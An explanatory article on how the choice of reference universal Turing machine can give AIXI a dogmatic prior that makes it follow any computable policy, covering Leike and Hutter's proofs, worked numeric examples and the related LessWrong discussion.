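# How the choice of universal Turing machine can make AIXI inert or arbitrary

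## What is AIXI, and where does the reference machine enter?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to describe how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it knows nothing about. AIXI follows the rule from decision theory that an agent should take the action with the highest expected reward. It calculates expected reward using Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with short programs. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful as a definition against which to compare agents that people can build.

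The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In AIXI, a universal Turing machine serves as the language. This is an idealised computer that can simulate every other computer, given a suitable program. The theory does not specify which universal machine to use. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that this choice, which had looked like a detail for years, can make AIXI follow almost any policy, including doing nothing.

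### Agent, environment, history

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. The sets of possible actions and percepts are both finite, and every reward lies between 0 and 1.

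A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. An environment, written ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. An environment can have unlimited memory, so an action at step 1 can greatly reduce the agent's reward at step 1,000. It can also contain traps, which are situations that no later action can escape. The only restriction is that percepts up to step t may not depend on actions after step t.

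AIXI considers every computable environment, where "computable environment" is the usual shorthand for a member of a slightly wider class, the lower semicomputable environments. An environment is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate each of its probabilities from below, ever more closely, even if there is no way to compute how close the approximation is. The probabilities of the possible next percepts may also add up to less than 1. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the environment stops or the agent dies, though Leike and Hutter regard it as mainly a technical trick that nothing else depends on.

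### Discounting and value

An agent that lives forever may collect an infinite sum of rewards, and infinite sums are no help in ranking policies. The standard cure is a discount function γ, which assigns each step t a weight γₜ of zero or more, with a finite total. The tail sum Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + … is the weight that remains from step t onward. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is then

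V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …],

where E stands for the expectation when π acts in ν from h onward. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. An environment that pays reward 1 forever gives every policy the value 1, and the literature calls it heaven. Hell pays 0 forever and gives every policy the value 0. Very short programs compute both.

The most common choice is geometric discounting, γₜ = γ^t for a fixed number γ below 1. The steps after the next k then have a fraction γ^k of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps have just over 99% of that weight, so the agent's effective horizon is 459 steps at a tolerance of 1%. Other discount functions drop to zero. If Γₘ₊₁ = 0, nothing after step m affects the agent's value, so the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps.

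Because of discounting, two policies that take the same actions for the first k steps have nearly equal values when k is large. Many of the later proofs rely on this. The policies have equal expected rewards over those steps in every environment, and the remaining steps carry only Γₖ₊₁ of the total weight Γ₁. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two values at the start differ by at most Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁. For example, when γ = 0.99, a policy that copies another for 459 steps has a value within 0.01 of the other's, whatever it does afterward.

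A policy is optimal in an environment if no other policy has a higher value there after any history. An optimal policy always exists because there are finitely many actions and percepts and the discount weights have a finite sum.

### The universal mixture

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. AIXI does not know it, and plans against a blend of all the candidates instead. Give every computable environment ν a weight w(ν) greater than zero, with all the weights together adding up to at most 1. Such a list of weights is a universal prior, and it defines a universal mixture ξ:

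ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

Each side is the probability of seeing the percepts e₁ to eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ, and the sum runs over all computable environments. The usual weight is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment ν. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine U, called the reference machine, print ν's number in a list of all the environments. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets the weight 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight.

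There is another way to arrive at a universal mixture, and it needs no list. Let U be a monotone machine, one that reads its input in one direction and writes its output in one direction, so that it can never take back what it has written. Feed it the agent's actions on one tape and the results of fair coin flips on another. Then ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) is the probability that the output begins with e₁…eₜ. The coin flips begin with any particular string p of |p| bits with probability 2^(−|p|), and so

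ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the shortest input strings p on which U, given the actions, writes those percepts. Nobody has to impose a preference for short programs here, because random bits hit on a short program more often than on a long one. The two definitions are equivalent in the theory, though they need not produce exactly the same numbers.

Experience shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. After a history h, the weight of ν becomes w(ν) · ν(h)/ξ(h). If an environment gave probability 1 to percepts to which the mixture as a whole gave only 1/4, its weight quadruples. If it gave them probability 0, it drops out for good. A policy's value in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, taken with these updated weights:

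V(π, ξ | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν | h).

AIXI is any policy that is optimal in ξ. If two actions tie for the highest value, the definition allows either. The reference machine affects AIXI only through the program lengths that determine the weights in ξ. Hutter (2003) wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the model "(slightly)" depends on the choice of machine.

### Why a predictor can afford a change of machine

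In the theory of prediction, the invariance theorem gave good grounds for that "slightly". If U and U′ are universal machines, some fixed program, called a compiler, makes U′ run the programs of U. Putting the compiler in front of any program for U gives a program for U′ with the same output. So if the compiler is c bits long, an object's Kolmogorov complexity on U′ exceeds its complexity on U by at most c.

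The theorem implies that a poor choice of machine can do only limited harm to a predictor. Suppose Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence x of zeros and ones by always choosing the symbol that the mixture makes more probable. The shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the mixture, so the probability that the mixture assigns to the true sequence never falls below that figure. An error can happen only where the mixture gave the true symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so every error at least halves the probability assigned so far. The method can therefore make at most K(x) errors, however long the sequence runs. Changing the machine raises this bound to at most K(x) + c, so a compiler of 1,000 bits adds at most 1,000 errors to the bound for the whole sequence. Leike points out that this constant can be large enough to rule out any machine-independent guarantee over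 a finite time, but in the long run the method succeeds even with a terrible machine.

The argument requires the predictor to learn the right answer whatever it guessed, and an agent cannot count on that. Hutter illustrated the problem with two environments in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, action 0 leads to heaven and action 1 to hell; in the other, the outcomes are swapped. Both environments have very short programs. Yet whichever action a policy takes first, it ends up in hell in one of them and never earns reward again, even after it discovers its mistake. Lost reward therefore cannot be bounded in terms of program length.

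An agent can make many errors even in an environment without traps. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of many actions earns a reward, and it is the same one at every step. A policy can only try the actions in some order, and in the worst case it tries the right one last. With 2^20 actions, about 20 bits are enough to specify the right one. A predictor facing a 20-bit secret would make about 20 errors, but the agent may make more than a million. Hutter did not consider this a flaw in AIXI, reasoning that no agent ignorant of its environment could do better.

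As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will bring converges to the true value. But it gathers no evidence about actions it never takes, so its estimates for those actions can stay wrong forever. The prior can therefore permanently determine which actions AIXI takes. In 2015, Leike and Hutter reported that no invariance theorem was known for AIXI and showed that none can exist.

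### The mixing lemma

Several of their constructions, among them the one that makes AIXI follow a chosen policy, need a way to tilt a universal mixture towards an environment of one's choice without losing its universality. A short lemma provides it. Let ξ be a universal mixture whose weights w a program can approximate from below, and let ρ be any one computable environment. Choose two rational numbers, q greater than 0 and q′ at least 0, with a sum of at most 1. Then

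ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is again a universal mixture.

The proof consists of writing down the new weights and checking the three conditions that define a universal prior. Every environment ν other than ρ gets weight q · w(ν), and ρ gets q · w(ρ) + q′. The new weights are all positive because q and the old weights are. They sum to at most q + q′, which is at most 1. A program can still approximate them from below because q and q′ are rational.

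Universality only requires that every environment get some positive weight, so ρ can have a weight of 0.999 while all other environments share the remaining 0.001. ρ can be any environment in the class, even one that contains a copy of ξ, because a mixture with weights of this kind is itself one of the computable environments.

One can build the same thing as a machine U′ that reads the first bit of its random input. If the bit is 1, U′ simulates ρ, using the rest of the input as the source of ρ's randomness. If the bit is 0, U′ passes the rest of the input to the old machine U. Each bit is equally likely, so the mixture for U′ is ½ξ + ½ρ. To favor ρ more strongly, U′ can run U only if the input begins with n zeros and simulate ρ otherwise. The share of U is then 2^(−n). With ten zeros, it is 1/1024, and ρ has the other 1023/1024.

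U′ is universal because it runs every program that U runs, once n zeros are added to the front. The compiler is therefore only n bits long. If n is 10, a predictor that switched from U to U′ could make at most ten more errors on a computable sequence.

An agent can fare quite differently. Suppose AIXI must begin by going left or right. Under the old mixture ξ, going left and then acting optimally has value 0.40, and going right and then acting optimally has value 0.70. The favoured environment ρ pays reward 1 forever if the first move is left and 0 forever if it is right. Before any evidence comes in, each move's value in the new mixture is the weighted average of its values under ξ and ρ.

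| First move | Value in ξ | Value in ρ | Value in ½ξ + ½ρ | Value with ten zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.9994 |
| Right | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.0007 |

AIXI goes right with U as its reference machine and left with either version of U′. A smaller bias toward ρ would have been enough, because AIXI prefers left once the share of ρ exceeds about 23 percent.

In this example the damage need not last. Suppose the real environment gives a reward of 0.4 after the move to the left. ρ had ruled that out, so it loses its extra weight, and from the second step on AIXI holds the beliefs it would have held with U after the same history. A single percept cancels odds of 1,023 to 1 because AIXI's own move tested ρ. AIXI would never test a favoured environment that differs from the real one only after moves AIXI avoids.

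### From Hutter's expectation to the negative results

In his first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter called the theory "parameterless" and said he had strong arguments that the agent is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He also conceded that it was difficult to prove rigorously in which sense the agent is optimal. In December of that year, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, he again said he had strong arguments, this time that the agent behaves optimally in any computable environment.

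Hutter's main claim in the 2003 report was "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". He argued for it largely by analogy with prediction. The mixture converges to the true environment along the history that the agent actually produces, an agent that knows the true environment acts optimally, and no other agent seemed likely to approach that optimal behavior faster. He acknowledged that this was not a proof, writing that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove". By the time his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2005, he had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the Legg–Hutter score, which measures a policy's intelligence by its value in a universal mixture. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. *One Decade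 of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still presented AIXI as apparently the first sound and complete theory of a universal optimal rational agent.

In 2010, Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI's value does not approach the best possible value in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter credit a 2014 paper by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, who invented AIXI, with foreseeing that a bad machine could do serious harm. Leike and Hutter constructed such machines in their own paper, published in the proceedings of the 2015 Conference on Learning Theory. They describe its results, which undermine AIXI's claim to optimality, as "entirely negative" and conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine.

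Jan Leike submitted his doctoral thesis, supervised by Hutter, to the Australian National University in November 2016. In it, he restates the 2015 results and extends the theorem on Pareto optimality to policies that choose their actions partly at random. He reworks the proof about obedience to an arbitrary policy so that it also covers classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture, and he adds a contrived machine aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. He also proves a positive result for an agent that repeatedly draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one.

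## How can a reference machine make AIXI follow any computable policy?

For every computable policy, Leike and Hutter constructed an environment that behaves exactly as the agent would otherwise have expected for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, the environment gives reward 0 forever. A reference machine that assigns this environment most of the weight makes AIXI follow the policy, because AIXI could find out whether departing really leads to 0 reward only by risking all its future reward. The environment keeps its weight because AIXI never takes an action that would test it.

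Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior dogmatic because it makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary "dogmatic ideology". Ten years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a framework for agents that learn alongside other learning agents. Its appendix on AIXI cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of a universal prior with which AIXI never converges to optimal behavior.

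### The theorem

Take any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any number ε greater than 0. There is a universal mixture ξ′ such that, for every history h that is consistent with π and satisfies

V(π, ξ | h) > ε,

the action π(h) is the only optimal action in ξ′.

A history is consistent with π if every action in it is the one π gives at that point. The empty history is consistent with every policy, so the theorem can apply from the start. If π's value in ξ is above ε there, AIXI takes π's first action, and the new history is again consistent with π. The same reasoning applies at every later step until π's value in ξ drops to ε or lower.

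The condition concerns the reward that an agent using the old mixture ξ would expect from π after the same history. The statement does not involve the real environment, so whoever builds ξ′ does not need to know which environment the agent will face. Because π(h) is the only optimal action, AIXI takes it whatever its rule for breaking ties.

The policy π has to be computable because the threat works only if the environment can detect departures from π. π can still be any behavior that somebody could program, such as doing nothing, always turning left, or playing passable chess. The proof doesn't depend on how good π is, so with a good π, the same construction would give a version of AIXI that acts sensibly from its first step.

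### The environment that carries the threat

Call the threatening environment ν. Its probabilities follow three rules:

- If every action so far agrees with π, then ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).
- If the first departure came at step k, and every percept from step k onward is (0, 0), meaning observation 0 and reward 0, then ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ξ(e₁…eₖ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₖ₋₁).
- In all other cases the probability is 0.

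Suppose π is the policy of idling. An agent that idles for three steps in ν sees percepts with the same probabilities that ξ assigns them. If it moves at step 4, the response to that move and every percept after it are (0, 0), even if the agent goes back to idling at step 5.

The environment ν is one of the computable environments, as the mixing lemma requires. To approximate its probabilities from below, a program first runs π on the history to check whether the actions match π's, which takes finite time because π is computable. Until the actions first depart from π, the program approximates ξ. From then on, the only possible percept is (0, 0).

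The environment ν copies the whole mixture ξ, which gives positive probability to every finite sequence of percepts. Along π, ν gives each sequence the same probability as ξ does, so no percept can count against ν more than it counts against ξ. If ν instead copied a single world in which idling gives a reward of exactly 0.2 per step, one reward of 0.3 would refute it, just as a single percept refuted the favoured environment in the left-or-right example.

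### The mixture and a machine that produces it

The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

By the mixing lemma, this is a universal mixture whenever ε is a rational number no greater than 1. If ε is irrational, we can replace it with a slightly smaller rational number, because the theorem then covers all the same histories and a few more.

One can build a machine U′ for this mixture out of the old machine U. Take ε = 1/8. U′ reads the beginning of its random input and then works in one of these ways:

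| Input begins with | What U′ does with the rest | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs U on it, but prints (0, 0) forever once an action departs from π | 1/2 |
| 0000 | Runs U on it | 1/16 |
| 0 followed by any other three bits | Prints nothing | 7/16 |

In the first mode, U′ runs a program for π alongside U and compares each action with the one π gives. As long as the actions match, U′ outputs U's percepts, which follow ξ's probabilities because the rest of the input is random. The first mode contributes ½ν to the mixture, and the second contributes (1/16)ξ, which is (ε/2)ξ. U′ is universal because it can run any program for U prefixed with four zeros.

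The silent inputs are there only to make the weights match the formula. If U′ treated them like inputs that begin with 1, the threat would have an even larger share of the weight, and the theorem would still hold.

### Why obedience never weakens the threat

Suppose AIXI has followed π throughout a history h. Then ν(h) = ξ(h), because ν has been copying ξ all along. Bayes' rule gives the threat the weight

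½ν(h)/ξ′(h) = ½ξ(h) / (½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε).

The probability ξ(h) cancels, so the result is the same for every such history, regardless of its length or rewards. The old mixture has the remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε).

AIXI still learns during this time. As percepts arrive, ξ shifts its weights toward the environments that predicted them, and ν changes with it. After a thousand steps of idling, AIXI predicts the results of further idling as well as it would have with the old machine. The only thing that stays fixed is how AIXI divides its belief between a world with the threat and the same world without it.

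The proof then compares the action that π gives with any other action. AIXI can take π's action and go on following π forever. The value of doing so is the same in ν as in ξ, so the weighted average is also the same:

(1/(1 + ε)) · V(π, ξ | h) + (ε/(1 + ε)) · V(π, ξ | h) = V(π, ξ | h).

The theorem assumes that this value is greater than ε. The best way of continuing after π's action is worth at least as much.

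If AIXI takes any other action, it gets nothing in ν, however it behaves afterwards. In ξ it gets at most 1, since no value exceeds 1. The departure is therefore worth at most

(1/(1 + ε)) · 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) · 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. Obedience is worth more than ε and departure less, so π's action is the only optimal one.

As long as π's value in ξ stays above ε, AIXI never follows π for a while and then deviates. The argument allows AIXI to plan a later deviation, since such a plan also begins with π's action. But when the time to deviate comes, the weight of the threat is unchanged, and the same comparison again favors following π.

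The theorem's condition is stricter than the proof requires. AIXI follows π whenever π's value in ξ is more than ε/(1 + ε) times that of the best departure. If ε is 0.1 and the best departure would bring 0.05 per step without the threat, then π needs an expected reward of only about 0.005 per step. AIXI leaves π once π's expected reward falls low enough.

### An agent that does nothing

Let π be the policy of idling, let ε be 0.1, and suppose that ξ expects a reward of 0.2 per step from idling after every history the agent meets. The threat then has weight 1/1.1, or 0.909, and the old mixture has 0.091. The agent's options look like this:

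| Next action | Value in ξ | Value in ν | Value in ξ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep idling | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Do something that would bring 0.50 per step | 0.50 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Do something that would bring 0.99 per step | 0.99 | 0 | 0.090 |

AIXI would take the third option with the old machine, but with U′ it idles because no departure can be worth more than 0.091, however high its value in ξ. Evidence about the alternatives doesn't change this. Suppose the agent's cameras show it a button, and all its observations suggest that pressing it will bring a reward of almost 1 at every later step. That evidence raises the value of pressing in ξ but leaves it at 0 in ν, where the agent would see the same images and then receive no reward once it pressed the button.

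The threat also increases how much an agent can lose from a brief experiment. Take geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, so that the next step carries 1% of the remaining weight. Suppose that under ξ, pressing the button wastes one step at worst, after which idling again yields a reward of 0.2 per step. An agent with the old machine would then risk a loss of 0.002. If pressing the button might instead bring a reward of 1 at every step, the experiment is worth making even when the chance of that is only about 0.25%. Under ξ′, a press that leads back to idling is worth 0.018 instead of 0.198. The possible loss is now 0.182, about 91 times as large, and no chance of success is high enough to justify the experiment.

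Nearly all of this loss arises because the punishment is permanent. If ν withheld only one reward after a departure and then went back to copying ξ, the agent could try the button for a loss of about 0.002, and its next reward could show that the environment does not punish departures. Leike and Hutter note that the dogmatic prior can keep a Bayesian agent from taking even one exploratory action.

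A threat with a weight below 0.909 can still keep this agent idle. If idling is worth 0.2 and the best alternative is worth nearly 1, any weight above 0.8 is enough. If the best alternative is worth 0.5, a weight of 0.6 is enough. The closer the alternatives are in value to following the policy, the less weight the threat needs.

### From good prospects to every environment

The theorem does not cover histories after which π's value in ξ is ε or less. An environment that never rewards π might produce such a history early on. Leike and Hutter address this in their first corollary by choosing ε small enough that no such history can occur until discounting has made the agent's behavior almost irrelevant.

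By the corollary, for every computable policy π and every δ > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that any policy optimal in ξ′ has a starting value within δ of π's in every environment, including environments that no program can compute. The mixture depends on π and δ but not on the environment.

To prove this, we first choose k large enough that, because of discounting, any two policies with the same first k actions have starting values less than δ apart. Since there are finitely many actions and percepts, there are finitely many histories of at most k steps, and π has a positive value in ξ after each of these histories. We can therefore choose a positive ε smaller than all these values and apply the theorem with it. AIXI then follows π for the first k steps, whatever percepts it receives, and the rewards after that contribute less than δ to its value.

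π's value is always positive because ξ never rules out better times. For each number of steps j, the class of computable environments contains one that copies ξ for j steps and then pays reward 1 forever. During those j steps, no evidence can distinguish it from ξ, so its weight afterwards is the same as at the start. After any history of j steps, therefore, π's value in ξ is at least that starting weight. To choose ε, it is enough to go below the smallest of these starting weights for j from 0 to k.

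With γ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.01, k is 459. If π always idles, some reference machine makes AIXI idle for at least 459 steps in every environment. This includes an environment where idling gives no reward and any movement would bring a reward of 1 on every step from then on. Idling has value 0 there and the best policy has value 1, but this version of AIXI gets less than 0.01. A smaller margin would keep the agent idle for longer.

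A second corollary, which Leike and Hutter titled "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI", covers agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. For any policy π, there is a universal mixture in which π's action is the only optimal one at each of the m steps, after every history consistent with π. AIXI therefore behaves exactly like π for as long as rewards count. The proof is the same as before, with m in place of k.

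This corollary also holds when π is not computable, because only finitely many of its actions fall within the agent's lifetime, and a program can store those in a table. If there are two possible percepts and the agent lives for ten steps, the table has 1,023 entries, one for each sequence of zero to nine percepts. With two possible actions, there are 2^1023 such tables, and each describes the only optimal behavior for AIXI with some reference machine.

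### Classes that do not contain their own mixture

The 2015 proof builds ν out of ξ and then gives ν its own weight. This works only if the class contains an environment that copies ξ. The class of lower semicomputable environments does, but many smaller classes do not. Suppose an agent's class contains only world A, where idling always gives a reward of 0.2, and world B, where it always gives 0.3. The mixture of A and B gives 0.2 with some probability and 0.3 otherwise, so it is a third world outside the agent's class.

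In his thesis of 2016, Leike removed the requirement by threatening the agent in each environment separately. Every environment μ gets a twin, written ρ_μ, which copies μ as long as the agent follows π and pays reward 0 forever after a departure. Each environment keeps a fraction ε of its old weight and hands the remaining 1 − ε to its twin. The total weight does not change, and every environment still has a positive weight. If ρ stands for the mixture of the twins, in which each has its original's old weight, the new mixture is

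ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ.

No single environment has to imitate the agent's whole state of uncertainty, since the twins do it together. Take worlds A and B with old weights of 0.6 and 0.4, let ε be 0.1, and suppose that the twins started with weights too small to matter. Before the first step, and after a reward of 0.3 for idling, the weights are:

| Environment | New weight at the start | Weight after a reward of 0.3 |
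|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0 |
| Twin of A | 0.54 | 0 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Twin of B | 0.36 | 0.90 |

The reward rules out world A and its twin. It does not distinguish B from B's twin, so their weights stay in the ratio one to nine. The agent has learned all it can about idling, and the threat is still as likely as it was at the start.

The same thing happens in general. Along π, ρ gives every history the same probability as ξ, so the weight of ρ stays at exactly 1 − ε. Departing from π earns nothing in the twins and at most 1 in the originals, so it is worth at most ε. Following π is worth more than ε by assumption, so the agent keeps following it. With ε = 0.1, a departure is now worth at most 0.1 instead of 0.091, and an agent that gets 0.2 per step from idling still idles.

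The class of environments must contain the twins so that the prior can put weight on them. The twin of a computable environment and a computable policy is itself computable, so the revised proof applies to the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can calculate exactly. That class does not contain its own mixture. The argument also does not use short programs or universal machines. It shows how someone who sets a Bayesian agent's prior can mislead the agent, provided that its hypotheses include the twins.

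### Heaven, Hell and "I am stupid"

The construction soon reached LessWrong, an online forum for discussions of reasoning and AI. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a post that LessWrong's *AIXI* page dates to August 10, 2015, Stuart Armstrong reduced the idea to an agent that outputs 0 or 1 and two environments called Heaven and Hell. Both environments give a small reward ε whenever the agent outputs 0. Heaven gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent outputs 1, whereas Hell gives no reward from the first 1 onward. The names therefore do not mean reward 1 forever and reward 0 forever in this example.

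Armstrong then chose a language in which Hell is more than 1/ε times as probable as Heaven. If ε = 0.01 and Hell is 200 times as probable, outputting 0 forever is worth 0.01, while outputting a 1 is worth at most the probability of Heaven, which is 1/201, or about 0.005. AIXI therefore outputs 0 at every step, and this holds for any discount function. Both environments give a reward of 0.01 for each 0, so the odds AIXI assigns stay at 200 to 1 even if it is actually in Heaven.

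One reader doubted that this behavior was stupid, since trying a 1 might really be too dangerous. It is too dangerous given AIXI's beliefs. AIXI calculates correctly, and an agent with good evidence for odds of 200 to 1 would be right to do the same. But AIXI has no evidence for these odds, which come from the choice of language.

Another commenter found a weakness in the example itself. Heaven and Hell both predict a reward of exactly ε for each 0, so an AIXI running in any ordinary world would soon receive some other reward and rule both out. The commenter instead proposed an agent that keeps printing "I am stupid". Its prior gives a weight of ε to a standard universal prior and the rest to a single environment. That environment returns percepts with the same probabilities as the standard prior as long as the agent prints the sentence, but gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent ever prints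 anything else.

This is the dogmatic prior with "always print that sentence" as its policy. Unlike in Armstrong's version, the threatening environment predicts any response the world makes to the sentence just as well as the standard prior does. Leike used the same weights, ε and 1 − ε, in his thesis a year later.

The commenter concluded that a prior must be more than universal for an agent to make decisions with it safely. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, an older LessWrong essay, raised the underlying question without discussing agents. It describes it as confusing that a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, has a universal Turing machine as a free parameter, and asks whether complexity is therefore subjective.

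## In which tasks does the dogma hold, and what breaks it?

A dogmatic prior keeps AIXI following a policy π as long as AIXI expects a reward above ε from it, so how long it does so depends on what π earns in the agent's environment. Leike and Hutter asked whether AIXI succeeds at least in every bandit problem, every Markov decision process and every sequence prediction task. Without an assumption about the reference machine, the answer is no for each class.

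### Slot machines, loops and sequences

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses among slot-machine arms with fixed but unknown odds. Suppose the left arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and the right arm does so with probability 0.9. Let π be the policy of always pulling left. As AIXI follows π, the old mixture ξ's estimate of the left arm's reward approaches about 0.1 per step. If ε is 0.01, that is ten times what the theorem requires, so AIXI keeps pulling left and gets an average of 0.8 less reward per step than it would from the right arm.

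A run of unrewarded pulls can interrupt this. Suppose ξ uses Laplace's rule to estimate the arm's chance of a reward as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k rewards in n pulls. With ε = 0.05, the theorem's guarantee lapses if the first 18 pulls give no reward, which has a probability of 15%. With ε = 0.01, it lapses only after 98 unrewarded pulls at the start, which has a probability of about one in 30,000. Whoever builds the machine can make a lapse as unlikely as they like by choosing a small enough ε.

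In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the latest percept and action. For example, a robot might circle through four rooms, one of which gives a reward of 0.4, while a door off the circuit leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, circling has a value between 0.099 and 0.102 wherever the robot stands. This is always above 0.05, so a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.05 keeps the robot from ever leaving the circuit.

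Leike and Hutter consider a sequence prediction task in which the agent earns 1 for each correct bit. Their example policy gets every third bit right, as always answering 0 would in the sequence 110110110…. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for this policy gets a third of the bits right, while an agent that guesses by coin flip gets about half right.

AIXI answers 0 even though it can recognise the pattern as well as a predictor with the same reference machine. Such a predictor would soon get every bit right, because for ε = 1/8 the compiler is only four bits long and adds at most four errors to the predictor's bound. AIXI still answers 0 because it gives the threat a weight of 8/9, so answering 1 is worth at most 1/9 to it, even if 1 is certain to be correct under ξ. Always answering 0 is worth about 1/3.

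### How poor rewards release the agent

As AIXI follows π, its estimate of what π will bring converges to the truth. If μ is the real environment, then with probability 1

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0

as the history h grows. The literature calls this on-policy convergence. It holds because μ is one of the environments in the mixture, so ξ always gives the actual percepts at least w(μ) times their true probability. A mixture that kept misjudging the future would keep losing probability relative to μ and would eventually fall below that floor.

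This convergence protects a dogma only if following π yields reward. Suppose instead that every percept along π is (0, 0), and consider an environment σ that returns the same percepts along π but gives reward 1 forever after any departure. Since σ is computable, the dogmatic prior gives it some starting weight w. While AIXI follows π, σ predicts every percept with certainty, so its weight never falls below w and the expected reward from departing is always at least w. If AIXI followed π forever, its estimate of its own future reward would converge to 0 and drop below w. Since AIXI maximizes expected reward, it must depart at some point, though this may take a very long time because w can be tiny.

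After the departure, any percept other than (0, 0) permanently refutes the threat. In the bandit problem, a single reward from the right arm is enough.

If the right arm pays nothing on that first pull, the threat survives and gains weight. But it no longer affects what AIXI does, because it now predicts a reward of 0 after every action, including a return to π. The actions differ in value only under ξ, so AIXI chooses exactly as it would with the old machine after the same history. The dogma therefore ends the first time AIXI departs from π, however the environment responds. AIXI may still explore poorly, since the old machine may have biases of its own.

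### An agent that looks one step ahead

An agent with a horizon of one step maximizes only its next reward. Leike and Hutter note that such an agent succeeds at sequence prediction because it is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". We can see why by checking the theorem's condition at the steps where π errs.

In the sequence 110110110…, the policy π of always answering 0 earns nothing at two steps out of three. An agent with γ = 0.99 averages over these steps and expects about 1/3 from π. A one-step agent that has learned the pattern expects almost nothing from π whenever the next bit is 1, so π's value falls below ε. The real environment, in which answering 1 then earns 1, still has at least its starting weight because it has predicted every percept correctly. The agent therefore expects more from answering 1 than from following π, and the reward it receives for doing so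 shows that the threat was false.

The number of errors is also bounded. Let p be the current weight of the real environment. The correct answer has an expected reward of at least p, so AIXI gives a wrong answer only if that answer's expected reward is also at least p. It then receives 0, which had a probability of at most 1 − p under the mixture. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the real environment rises to at least p/(1 − p), so 1/p falls by at least 1. Since 1/p cannot fall below 1, the total number of errors is less than the starting value of 1/p.

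In the dogmatic mixture, the real environment's starting weight is at least ε/2 times its original weight. If the original weight was 1/1024 and ε is 0.1, the bound on errors rises by a factor of 20, from 1,024 to 20,480. The dogma can therefore delay learning but not prevent it.

The same agent does not leave an arm that gives a reward of 0.2 on every pull. The punishment starts with the action that departs from π, so even an agent that considers only the next reward would lose by switching. With ε = 0.1, pulling the familiar arm is worth 0.2 at every step, and trying another is worth at most 0.091. Leike and Hutter's remark about hedonism therefore applies to prediction, where π sometimes receives no reward, but not to every task.

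The table compares the two horizons once the agent has learned what π earns.

| What π earns | Value of π with γ = 0.99 | Lowest value of π with a one-step horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every pull of an arm | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 on a tenth of pulls, at random | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 in one room out of four | 0.099 to 0.102 | 0 |
| 1 for every third bit | 0.330 to 0.337 | 0 |

With ε = 0.05, the agent with γ = 0.99 stays with π in all four cases. The one-step agent stays with π on the two arms, but it leaves the loop at a room without reward if it expects any immediate reward elsewhere. It stays with an arm that gives rewards at random because the expected reward is the same before every pull. When the gaps between rewards are predictable, it can leave during a gap without giving up any immediate reward.

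### Other Bayesian agents and the ergodic exception

Leike concludes that a dogmatic prior can trap any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI, if the agent's class contains environments it cannot recover from and we can freely redistribute the prior's weights.

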